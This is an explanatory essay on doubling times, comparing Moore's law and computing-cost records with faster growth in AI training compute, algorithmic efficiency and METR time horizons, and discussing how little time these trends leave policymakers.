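# Doubling times of computing hardware and of AI capability, and how much time they leave policymakers

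## What a doubling time is and why the comparison is made

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to double when it grows by a constant percentage per year. Engineers have long described computing hardware this way. Under Moore's law, the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers now describe artificial intelligence (AI) in the same terms, and some measures of what AI models can do double every few months. Politicians and commentators compare the two rates and conclude that lawmakers have little time to regulate AI.

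Kevin Roose compared AI progress with Moore's law in the New York Times in April 2026, in an article that also ran in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). The article was about METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, and particularly about its chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Roose reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months, and more recently every three to four, and asked what it would mean if METR's curve kept climbing as Moore's had. The journalist Derek Thompson, describing the same chart, wrote of "the Moore's Law of AI".

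On 25 February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont cited METR's seven-month doubling in the Senate, said that Congress was far behind in understanding AI and that "we don't have a lot of time", and promised a bill to ban new AI data centres so that democracy could catch up (Congressional Record, 2026). He did not mention chips. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) plotted the doubling times of a dozen AI statistics against Moore's law in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, and warned that policymakers risk underestimating how fast and how disruptive the change will be. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, Philip Fox concludes from the seven-month doubling that no government is prepared.

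The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" that makes growth rates matter to legislatures. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. If policymakers act early, they may write rules that do nothing or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. A shorter doubling time makes the dilemma worse because capabilities change more during the months or years it takes to complete a study or pass a bill.

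### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when the amount it gains in each period is proportional to the amount already there. Savings at a fixed rate of interest are the familiar case. If x₀ is the starting value and T the doubling time, the value after a time t is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

After one doubling time, the exponent t/T equals 1 and the quantity is 2x₀. After two it is 4x₀, and after ten it is 1,024x₀. If the best model has a time horizon of one hour and T is seven months, the formula gives a time horizon of four hours for the best model 14 months later and 32 hours for the best model 35 months later. If the time horizon instead grew by one hour every seven months, it would reach six hours after 35 months.

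The same relation gives the doubling time T in years as ln 2 / ln(1 + r), where r is the annual growth rate and ln is the natural logarithm. A quantity that grows about 41% a year doubles in two years, and one that grows about 228% a year doubles in seven months.

Each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined. O'Neill and colleagues stress this property because people tend to expect change to continue in a straight line. A legislature that first notices a growing quantity at half its dangerous level has one doubling time left to act, however many decades the quantity took to get there. That is two years at the pace of Moore's law and under four months at the recent pace of the time-horizon chart.

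### How researchers estimate T

Taking logarithms turns the growth formula into a straight line:

log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T

To estimate a doubling time T, researchers take the logarithm of each data point, plot it against its date and fit a straight line. T is 1 divided by the slope if the logarithms are base 2, and ln 2 divided by the slope if they are natural logarithms. O'Neill and colleagues used this method for all their series, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents and the software business, applies it to METR's time horizons.

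Two points are enough for a rough estimate of T. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has an estimated time horizon of 4 minutes, and Fox gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings, in roughly 35 months, so T is about 4.7 months. This estimate is poor because an error in either point changes it, so researchers fit a line through many points.

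Fitting a line gives a value of T whether or not the growth was exponential, so the choice of data matters a great deal. O'Neill and colleagues started from a database of 298 variables and kept 158 whose fits met certain conditions, including that the line account for at least half of the variation in the data. They published 12 of these, so their list contains only variables that already looked exponential. The shortest doubling time on the list is actually a halving time. Based on five data points, the size of the smallest model able to score above 60% on a well-known test of general knowledge halved every 3.3 months.

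The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting date. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits one line to models since 2019 and another to models since 2023. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together, and about three months for models from 2025 alone. Shortening the doubling time from four months to three raises yearly growth from 8-fold to 16-fold.

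A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/T each year. The table lists this yearly factor for Moore's law, the long-run trend in time horizons, and a value inside the three-to-four-month range that Roose reported for recent models.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 7 months (time horizons, long-run trend) | 3.3 times | 11 times |
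| 3.6 months (time horizons, recent models) | 10 times | about 100 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor. A quantity that doubles every 7 months grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year, and cutting its doubling time to about 3.5 months raises that factor to more than 10.

Errors in T also distort forecasts more than errors in the current level. The formula therefore supports Fox's advice to policymakers to watch the slope of METR's curve more than its latest point. If the best model's true time horizon is 16 hours and not 12, every later milestone arrives 0.4 doublings sooner, which is less than three months when T is seven months. Going from tasks of one working day (8 hours) to tasks of one working year (2,000 hours), two of the milestones in *The Customer Is the Builder*, takes about eight doublings. That is more than four and a half years at seven months per doubling,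 but about two years and five months at 3.6 months. Both estimates assume that the trend continues, which no fit to past data can establish. The error bands in *The Customer Is the Builder* come from resampling the models 10,000 times, so they reflect variation among the models but not uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks.

### What is doubling

A doubling in AI may refer to what a chip can do, what goes into training a model, or what the finished model can do. Four terms help distinguish these meanings.

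A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. During training, a computer uses large amounts of data to adjust the model's internal settings until its outputs improve. A chip's speed, by contrast, is the number of operations it performs per second. Sanders told the Senate that training the most advanced models would soon require an octillion calculations, a 1 followed by 27 zeroes.

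A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Which models qualify changes as newer ones come out, so a trend in frontier models tracks the best systems available, not the typical system in use. A benchmark is a standardised test, usually with a fixed set of tasks, for measuring and comparing how AI systems perform.

O'Neill and colleagues give doubling times for AI chips, training compute and capability. The energy efficiency of leading AI hardware doubled every 22.7 months between 2016 and 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.6 to 29.2 months. This is close to the two years of Moore's law, though the estimate rests on only 12 data points. The training compute of frontier models doubled every 5.3 months between 2010 and 2024, and the length of task that models complete with 80% success doubled every 6.8 months between 2019 and late 2025. Both therefore grew several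 times faster than chip efficiency. Total private investment in AI and the number of AI patents granted worldwide grew more slowly than Moore's law, doubling every 27.1 and 30.4 months respectively.

The figures for chips and for training compute are counts, or close to it. An engineer can count the components on a chip and measure how many operations it performs per second or per unit of energy. A training run also consists of a definite number of operations, though outsiders often have to estimate it. These estimates vary in quality. The research organisation Epoch AI grades the entries in its database, and O'Neill and colleagues used only those graded "Confident".

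AI capability cannot be measured directly, so researchers infer it from tests. The result depends on the tasks they choose and on the statistical model that turns passes and failures into a score. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) contrast the time horizon, a statistical estimate open to criticism and improvement, with Moore's law, which concerns a physical quantity that can be measured directly. Without rerunning any tests, they reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks, using a more flexible statistical model. The estimates for several models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes changed substantially, some by enough to fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential rise, but they object to treating each point on the chart as a direct measurement.

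The inference is also becoming harder as the models improve. In the title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

O'Neill and colleagues describe a seven-month doubling as AI systems becoming over three times more capable each year, and over 1,000 times more capable within six years. The arithmetic is right, but these figures measure the length of tasks the systems can complete. A model that can finish a three-hour programming job where its predecessor managed one hour has a time horizon three times as long, but it is not necessarily three times as useful or as dangerous. O'Neill and colleagues add that it remains to be seen whether the trend holds for real-world tasks.

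## Records of how fast computing hardware has improved

Engineers and economists have tracked the number of components on a chip, processor speed, and the amount of computing per dollar and per unit of energy. People call all of these trends "Moore's law", but their doubling times differ and some have slowed sharply.

### Components on a chip

Moore's law began as an observation about manufacturing costs. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, considered how many components a chip should have to make each component as cheap as possible. Most of these components are transistors, the tiny switches that carry out a computer's logic. Adding components spreads the cost of the chip and its package over more of them. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, and beyond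 some point the cost of ruined chips outweighs the saving. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this number had been doubling roughly every year, and he projected about 1,000 components for 1970 and 65,000 for 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this trend on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964.

The forecast held up well. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, who had by then co-founded Intel, put the growth since 1959 at about 65,000-fold, or 16 doublings in 16 years. He attributed it to three causes. Chips had grown 20 times larger in area, and finer lines let manufacturers pack components 32 times more densely. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip on wiring and gaps between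 components.

Because these factors multiply, their doublings add up. Larger chips supplied about 4.3 of the 16 doublings, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.7. Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, while the other two trends could continue. Those two alone had been doubling the number of components every 1.7 years, and he forecast that the overall pace would slow to about one doubling every two years by 1980.

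The slowdown came almost at once. Moore had expected a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to keep the yearly pace going for a few more years. He recalled in a 2003 conference speech, published by Intel as *Keynote Transcript*, that errors in these memories kept them from working as planned.

Later records agree with the two-year figure. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the first logic chip, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million, which works out to one doubling every two years. Mollick (2006), a historical study of Moore's law, measured the density of 43 memory chips sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s and found a doubling time of 26 months.

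Mollick argues that Moore's law is a series of different laws, because Moore and others revised it whenever the industry changed. The early record also makes progress look smoother than it was. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he plotted only chips close to the limit of what manufacturers could make, and he had found none from those years. The chips on sale then would have fallen below the line.

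### Where "18 months" came from

Moore attributed the popular version of his law, a doubling every 18 months, to Dave House, an Intel colleague who had estimated the growth of processor performance. Performance rose faster than the number of transistors because the transistors were also getting faster. Moore told the 2003 conference that he himself had "said one year and two years." His figures for Intel processors since 1971 gave a doubling time of about 20 months.

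The mistake is widespread. *Extending Moore's Law*, a US government web page, attributes the 18-month doubling time to the 1965 article, and the economist William Nordhaus attributes it to the 1975 revision. Over ten years, a quantity grows 32-fold if it doubles every two years, about 100-fold if it doubles every 18 months, and 1,024-fold if it doubles every year.

### The cost of a computation

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) measured the performance users got from computers rather than what was on the chip. He collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to personal computers, and calculated the cost of a standard amount of computing on each, including the cost of running the machine. After adjusting for inflation, this cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

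Nearly all of that fall came after a break in the trend around 1944. Nordhaus found that the cost of a computation fell 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after 1980. These rates are continuously compounded, so the halving time is ln 2 divided by the rate, or 22 months for the first period and 13 months for the second. The pace also varied widely between decades. The cost halved every 3.2 years between 1975 and 1985, but every 11 months between 1985 and 1995.

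In the decade after 1945, the cost of computing was already halving about every 18 months, before anyone had built an integrated circuit. This decline therefore began before Moore's law and does not depend only on the number of components per chip.

These estimates depend on the choice of test, because later computers could do things that earlier machines could not. Nordhaus linked several measures, starting with the time needed to add numbers and ending with sets of programs for tasks such as image recognition. As a check, he had a personal computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this measure, it was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, close to the 410 billion given by his linked index.

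Two commercial benchmarks agreed less well. Run on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months, they showed performance per dollar improving by 24% and 38% a year, which implies doubling times of 2.9 and 1.8 years, although both estimates had large standard errors. Unlike component counts, estimates of computer performance therefore depend on the choice of tasks, as estimates of AI capability do.

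The price of whole computers fell more slowly than the cost of computing. The US government's price index for personal computers halved every 2.4 years between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus's measure of the cost of computing halved every 1.2 years between 1990 and 2002. This is partly because a computer also contains a case, a disk drive and other parts whose prices fall more slowly. In one 2005 computer priced at $809, the processor accounted for $218.

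### Energy efficiency and AI chips

Jonathan Koomey and colleagues (2011) found in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* that the number of computations per unit of electricity doubled about every 1.6 years from the 1946 ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to the personal computers of 2009. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* gives a doubling time of 1.5 years for the computing capacity of personal computers between 1975 and 2009. Koomey later found that improvement in energy efficiency at full load slowed after 2000, with each doubling taking more than two and a half years.

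The chips most relevant to AI are graphics processors (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw images, and other specialised chips known as AI accelerators. The usual measure is price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar buys. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), the price-performance of these chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021.

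The newest estimate of the doubling time is slightly shorter. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, covering 24 kinds of chip from 2023 to 2025. Price-performance grew 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, still gives 1.7 years.

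This growth was less steady than a fitted line suggests. Price-performance rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as customers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier. But a comparison over a longer period gives a doubling time similar to the fitted line's. Nvidia's GB300, released in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so a dollar buys 37 times as much performance. That is 5.2 doublings in about nine years, or one every 1.7 years.

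Price-performance also depends on how much profit the seller makes. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but it bases the TPU's price on what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300's on what Nvidia charges its customers. A change in Nvidia's prices would alter the trend even if the chips stayed the same. The figures also use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach.

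The table brings these records together, along with the estimate for the energy efficiency of AI hardware from Section 1.

| Quantity | Period | Data | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip at lowest cost | 1959–1964 | 5 data points | 12 months | Moore (1965) |
| Components on the most complex chips | 1959–1975 | Leading commercial chips | 12 months | Moore (1975) |
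| Transistors on a logic chip | 1971–2000 | First and last chip | 25 months | *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* |
| Density of memory chips | Late 1970s to mid-1990s | 43 chips | 26 months | Mollick |
| Processor performance | 1971–2003 | Intel processors | 20 months | Moore (2003) |
| Capacity of personal computers | 1975–2009 | Personal computers | 18 months | Our World in Data |
| Computing per dollar | 1945–1980 | Part of a set of 253 devices | 22 months | Nordhaus |
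| Computing per dollar | 1980–2006 | Part of the same set | 13 months | Nordhaus |
| Computations per unit of energy | 1946–2009 | Computers of all sizes | 19 months | Koomey and colleagues |
| AI hardware, energy efficiency | 2016–2024 | 12 data points | 23 months | O'Neill and colleagues |
| AI accelerators, price-performance | 2006–2021 | GPUs used for machine learning | About 24 months | Pilz and colleagues |
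| AI chips, price-performance | 2023–2025 | 24 chips, weighted by spending | 20 months | Epoch AI |

The doubling times range from about one year to just over two. After 1980, computing per dollar grew faster than the number of transistors on a chip, so "Moore's law" can mean a yearly growth factor of 1.4 or 1.9, depending on which measure the speaker means. The recent doubling times for AI chips are all fairly close to the familiar two years.

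### How engineers achieved the doublings

After 1975, progress came mainly from smaller transistors. As Moore explained in 2003, each new generation of manufacturing shrank the lines on a chip to about 0.7 times their previous width. Since 0.7 squared is about a half, twice as many transistors fitted in the same area. A generation used to take about three years, but those shortly before 2003 took two.

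Shrinking a transistor also made it faster without making the chip hotter. Moore had noted this in 1965, and Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rules in 1974, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Engineers call the result Dennard scaling. The power that a transistor uses in switching on and off is proportional to

C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (the electric charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the number of times it switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance also falls by k, and the transistor can switch k times as fast. Its power becomes

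(C/k) · (V/k)² · (k · f) = C · V² · f / k²

Each transistor uses 1/k² as much power, but k² times as many fit in the same area, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. With k at about 1.4, each generation had twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast, without using more power.

This depended on lowering the voltage every time. Transistors leak current even when they are switched off, and the leakage grows steeply as engineers lower the voltage at which the transistors switch. In 2003 Moore recalled that the industry had gone from 12 volts to 5, then to about 3 and below, and he suspected the limit was around one volt. He also warned that power lost to leakage was rising exponentially. By the mid-2000s voltages had almost stopped falling. If V stays fixed in the formula while f rises as before, the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

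Chipmakers responded by limiting clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second. In Nordhaus's data, the typical clock speed rose tenfold between the 1990s and the years 2000 to 2006, when it reached 1.8 billion cycles per second. At that pace it would have passed 400 billion within another 20 years, but today's processors run at only a few billion.

Transistors kept getting smaller, so more fit on each chip, and designers used the extra ones to do more work at the same time. They put several processors on one chip, while GPUs have thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. This suits AI because training a model is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which divides easily into parts. Parallel hardware helps much less when each step of a program has to wait for the one before.

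Designers also made the arithmetic less precise. A conventional scientific calculation may store each number in 32 or 64 binary digits (bits), but AI models can often train well with 16 or 8. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip of a given size can process more of them per second. Hardware support for them raised price-performance by up to another factor of ten, according to Pilz and colleagues.

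Gains from lower precision will run out, much as Moore expected in 1975 that gains from clever circuit design would. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes only three halvings, and a number needs at least one bit. Epoch AI's figure of 1.7 years mostly excludes these gains. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that doubles its speed only by halving the bits per number scores no higher.

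### Why the trend lasted

Moore's law held partly because companies planned around it. In *Gordon E. Moore* (1997), an interview with W. Wayt Gibbs for *Scientific American*, Moore said it had become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Firms knew they had to keep up with it to remain competitive, so they spent what was necessary. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, drew up roadmaps based on existing trends, and each company then tried to get ahead of them. Later roadmaps were international. The roadmaps helped because a new generation of chips requires many suppliers to have their machines and materials ready at the same time.

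Companies that fell behind lost sales to competitors. Mollick describes the race in the early 1980s to sell 64-kilobit memory chips. Most American firms tried new techniques that they hoped to use in the following generation, and ran into delays. Japanese firms, which had taken part in a government-subsidised joint research programme, upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Mollick argues that before there was foreign competition, the American delays would have postponed the whole generation. The Americans lost the market by attempting too much at once, which also shows why firms did not try to improve chips much faster than the trend.

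Keeping up with Moore's law became steadily more expensive. Moore estimated in 1997 that the industry was spending $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development, and said that work his colleagues had once done "relatively casually" now took teams of people with doctorates.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that keeping chip density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The paper adds up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divides the total by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have paid for.

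"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats the growth rate of chip density as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. It assumes that density grew at a constant rate from 1971 to 2014, doubling about every two years, so an 18-fold rise in researchers implies an 18-fold fall in productivity, or a halving about every ten years. At 2014 productivity, a research workforce the size of 1971's would have needed about 36 years to double chip density.

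The figure depends on whose spending counts. In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues counted research across the industry in other ways and found increases between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but that is a poor guide to the industry as a whole because Intel was tiny in 1971. If the data miss some early research, the true increase is smaller. But if Moore's law had already begun to slow by 2014, researchers were achieving even less than the calculation assumes.

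Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary from a Washington research organisation, disputes the idea that research has become "harder". Chips had become tens of millions of times denser since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling was a far bigger step than the first. On this view, it is unsurprising that a doubling now takes many more researchers, and there was never a good reason to expect a fixed number of them to produce exponential growth.

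This objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't change the measured rise in research effort. Chip density kept doubling every two years because the industry doubled its research effort about once a decade. Anyone who extends the trend into the future assumes that companies will keep increasing their effort and that the extra researchers will still be enough to sustain it.

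## Why the compute used to train AI has grown faster than chips

Until about 2010, the compute used to train AI models doubled roughly every two years, at about the same rate as chip performance. Since then it has doubled every five or six months. Most of this growth came from developers using more chips and running them for longer, because the chips themselves did not improve that fast.

### Estimates of the doubling time

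OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gave the first widely cited figure, reporting that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that plays the board game Go. Doubling every two years would have given only a 7-fold increase. The original text, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, put this figure at 12-fold because it took Moore's law to mean doubling every 18 months.

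OpenAI estimated the compute of each training run in one of two ways, and used both where it could. The first method counts the operations. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times, with about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Each step is two operations, and learning from an image takes about three times as much work as classifying it. The second method multiplies the chips' peak speed by the running time and by the share of peak speed they reached, usually assumed to be a third. Both methods give about 500 quadrillion operations for AlexNet. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. An error of that size is at most 1.6 doublings out of 18, so the choice of models affects the result more than counting errors do.

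Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 milestone systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Training compute doubled every 21 months between 1952 and 2010, and every 5.7 months after that. From late 2015, a few companies also trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. Across 16 of these larger models, compute doubled every 9.9 months, though Sevilla and colleagues warn that the slower rate may be noise.

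This explains much of the gap between the two estimates. OpenAI fitted one line to 15 systems, starting with ordinary ones and ending with AlphaGo Zero, an exceptionally large one, which made the line steeper. A later analysis by Alex Lyzhov had the opposite problem and found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

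Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten trained with the most compute when it was released. The compute used to train these models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year between 2010 and May 2024. Growth slowed around 2018, to a factor of 4.2 a year if the two largest AlphaGo systems are excluded, or 3.3 if they are included. Training compute for language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from 2017, but it started from a low level, and after catching up with the frontier in 2020 it grew by a factor of about 5 a year.

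| Source | Period | Models | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2010 | 19 milestone systems | 21.3 months | 1.5 times |
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 15 large training runs | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | 72 regular-scale systems | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2015–2022 | 16 large-scale systems | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
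| Epoch AI | 2010–2024 | Ten largest at any date | 5.0 months | 5.3 times |
| Epoch AI | 2018–2024 | The same, without AlphaGo | 5.8 months | 4.2 times |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 2010–2024 | 47 frontier models | 5.3 months | 4.8 times |
| Epoch AI | Since 2020 | Five largest language models at any date | 5.2 months | 5 times |

O'Neill and colleagues report a narrow 95% confidence interval for the doubling time, 5.1 to 5.5 months, but it assumes a constant growth rate over 14 years, and the slowdown around 2018 makes that assumption doubtful. For growth since 2020, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year, which is a doubling time of 4.6 to 6.0 months.

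Even the newest trend line may not describe the last two years well. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 in 2025 than it had for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. It had turned to post-training, which follows a model's main training stage, and applied it to a smaller model. This comparison covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. In mid-2026, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was still that of Grok 4, a model from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have been almost five times as high by then. Either growth has slowed or developers have not disclosed enough for outsiders to estimate their larger runs.

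### More money, more chips and longer runs

A doubling time of 5.3 months means growth of 2^(12/5.3), or 4.8 times a year. Chip price-performance, which doubles about every two years, supplies a factor of 1.4. Dividing one by the other leaves 3.4:

4.8 = 1.4 × 3.4

Spending on the largest training runs must therefore have grown about 3.4 times a year. This is almost the same as the 3.5 times a year that Epoch AI estimates for training costs. Better price-performance accounts for only 0.5 of the 2.26 doublings in training compute each year, or 22%.

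Epoch AI has also split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a training run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. More chips therefore account for about two fifths of the doublings, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The three factors multiply to 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on one or more of them. The chip speeds are not adjusted for price, and part of their increase reflects developers buying more expensive chips.

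Run length cannot keep growing at this rate. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date. Starting the run d years before that date gives it more time, but ties it to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve by a factor g each year, the useful work the run does is proportional to

d · g^(−d)

This is greatest when d = 1/ln g. Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves 1.35 times a year and methods 3 times, so g is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. It expects frontier runs to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Run length has recently grown about 1.4 times a year. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to 3.6 times, a doubling time of 6.5 months, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

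### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a scaling law, a formula that relates a language model's error to its size and training data:

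L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters (adjustable settings), D is the amount of training text, E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of text more effective by a constant percentage every year, and fitted those two rates to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up to the growth in efficiency. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate is equivalent to efficiency improving 2.7 times a year.

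The interval is wide because developers introduced better methods and larger training runs at the same time, and the data do not clearly separate their effects. The calculation also treats all developers as having equally good methods on any given date.

Later estimates vary even more widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement at 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. To isolate the effect of methods, they needed to know how much more capable a model becomes when only its compute increases. They had enough data to estimate this for three families of Meta's Llama models, which led to estimates of 4, 5 and 20 times a year for the improvement in methods.

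At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match them with much less compute without being much more efficient than the best models available when those were released. The 60× figure is therefore a better guide to how quickly other developers catch up than to progress at the frontier.

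Anson Ho, a lead author of both the 2024 and 2025 estimates, considers the evidence weak. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he guesses that the gain is tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He thinks better training data may explain much of it. One technique, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

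### How general the efficiency gains are

The 2024 estimate, extended over the years to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold improvement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations behind this estimated gain. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Most cut compute by less than half, and all the tested innovations together gave a gain of less than 10-fold. From the published literature, the researchers estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another 10-fold, so they could explain a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

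Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data supplied 88% of the doublings in that gain.

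If this is right, much of the measured progress in methods came from using a few inventions at ever larger scale. The evidence is thin, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* separately reviewed past innovations and also found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

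*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to training compute, based on one benchmark's scores for 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Over that period, methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold, while the compute used to train the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold.

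The second number makes the contrast look larger than it is because it compares GPT-4.5 with Llama 2 70B, which used far less compute than GPT-4, a model already available at the time. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows only 25-fold in two years. The 7.5-fold gain over roughly 20 months is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the earlier estimates. Efficiency mattered more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold.

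### Effective compute

Researchers combine the two kinds of growth by multiplying them:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If efficiency has doubled since a chosen starting date, a training run achieves what would have taken twice the compute at that date. With training compute growing 4.8 times a year and efficiency 2.7 times, effective compute grows about 13 times a year. The doubling times combine as

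1/T = 1/5.3 + 1/8.4

which gives 3.2 months. The confidence interval for efficiency alone stretches this to anywhere between 2.4 and 3.9 months.

Ho and colleagues (2024) made the same calculation for 2014 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold and efficiency 22,000-fold, so effective compute grew 22 billion-fold. They were cautious about this number because no two models in their data showed an efficiency gain anywhere near 22,000-fold.

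The two factors may also not be independent, although multiplying them makes them look that way. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, part of the 2.7-fold gain in efficiency depends on the 4.8-fold growth in training compute, and efficiency would improve more slowly if that growth stopped.

### Whether the money can keep growing

If the cost of training runs grew 3.5-fold each year, a $1 billion run in 2026 would be followed by a $150 billion run in 2030. Meta plans to spend up to $145 billion on all its capital investment in 2026.

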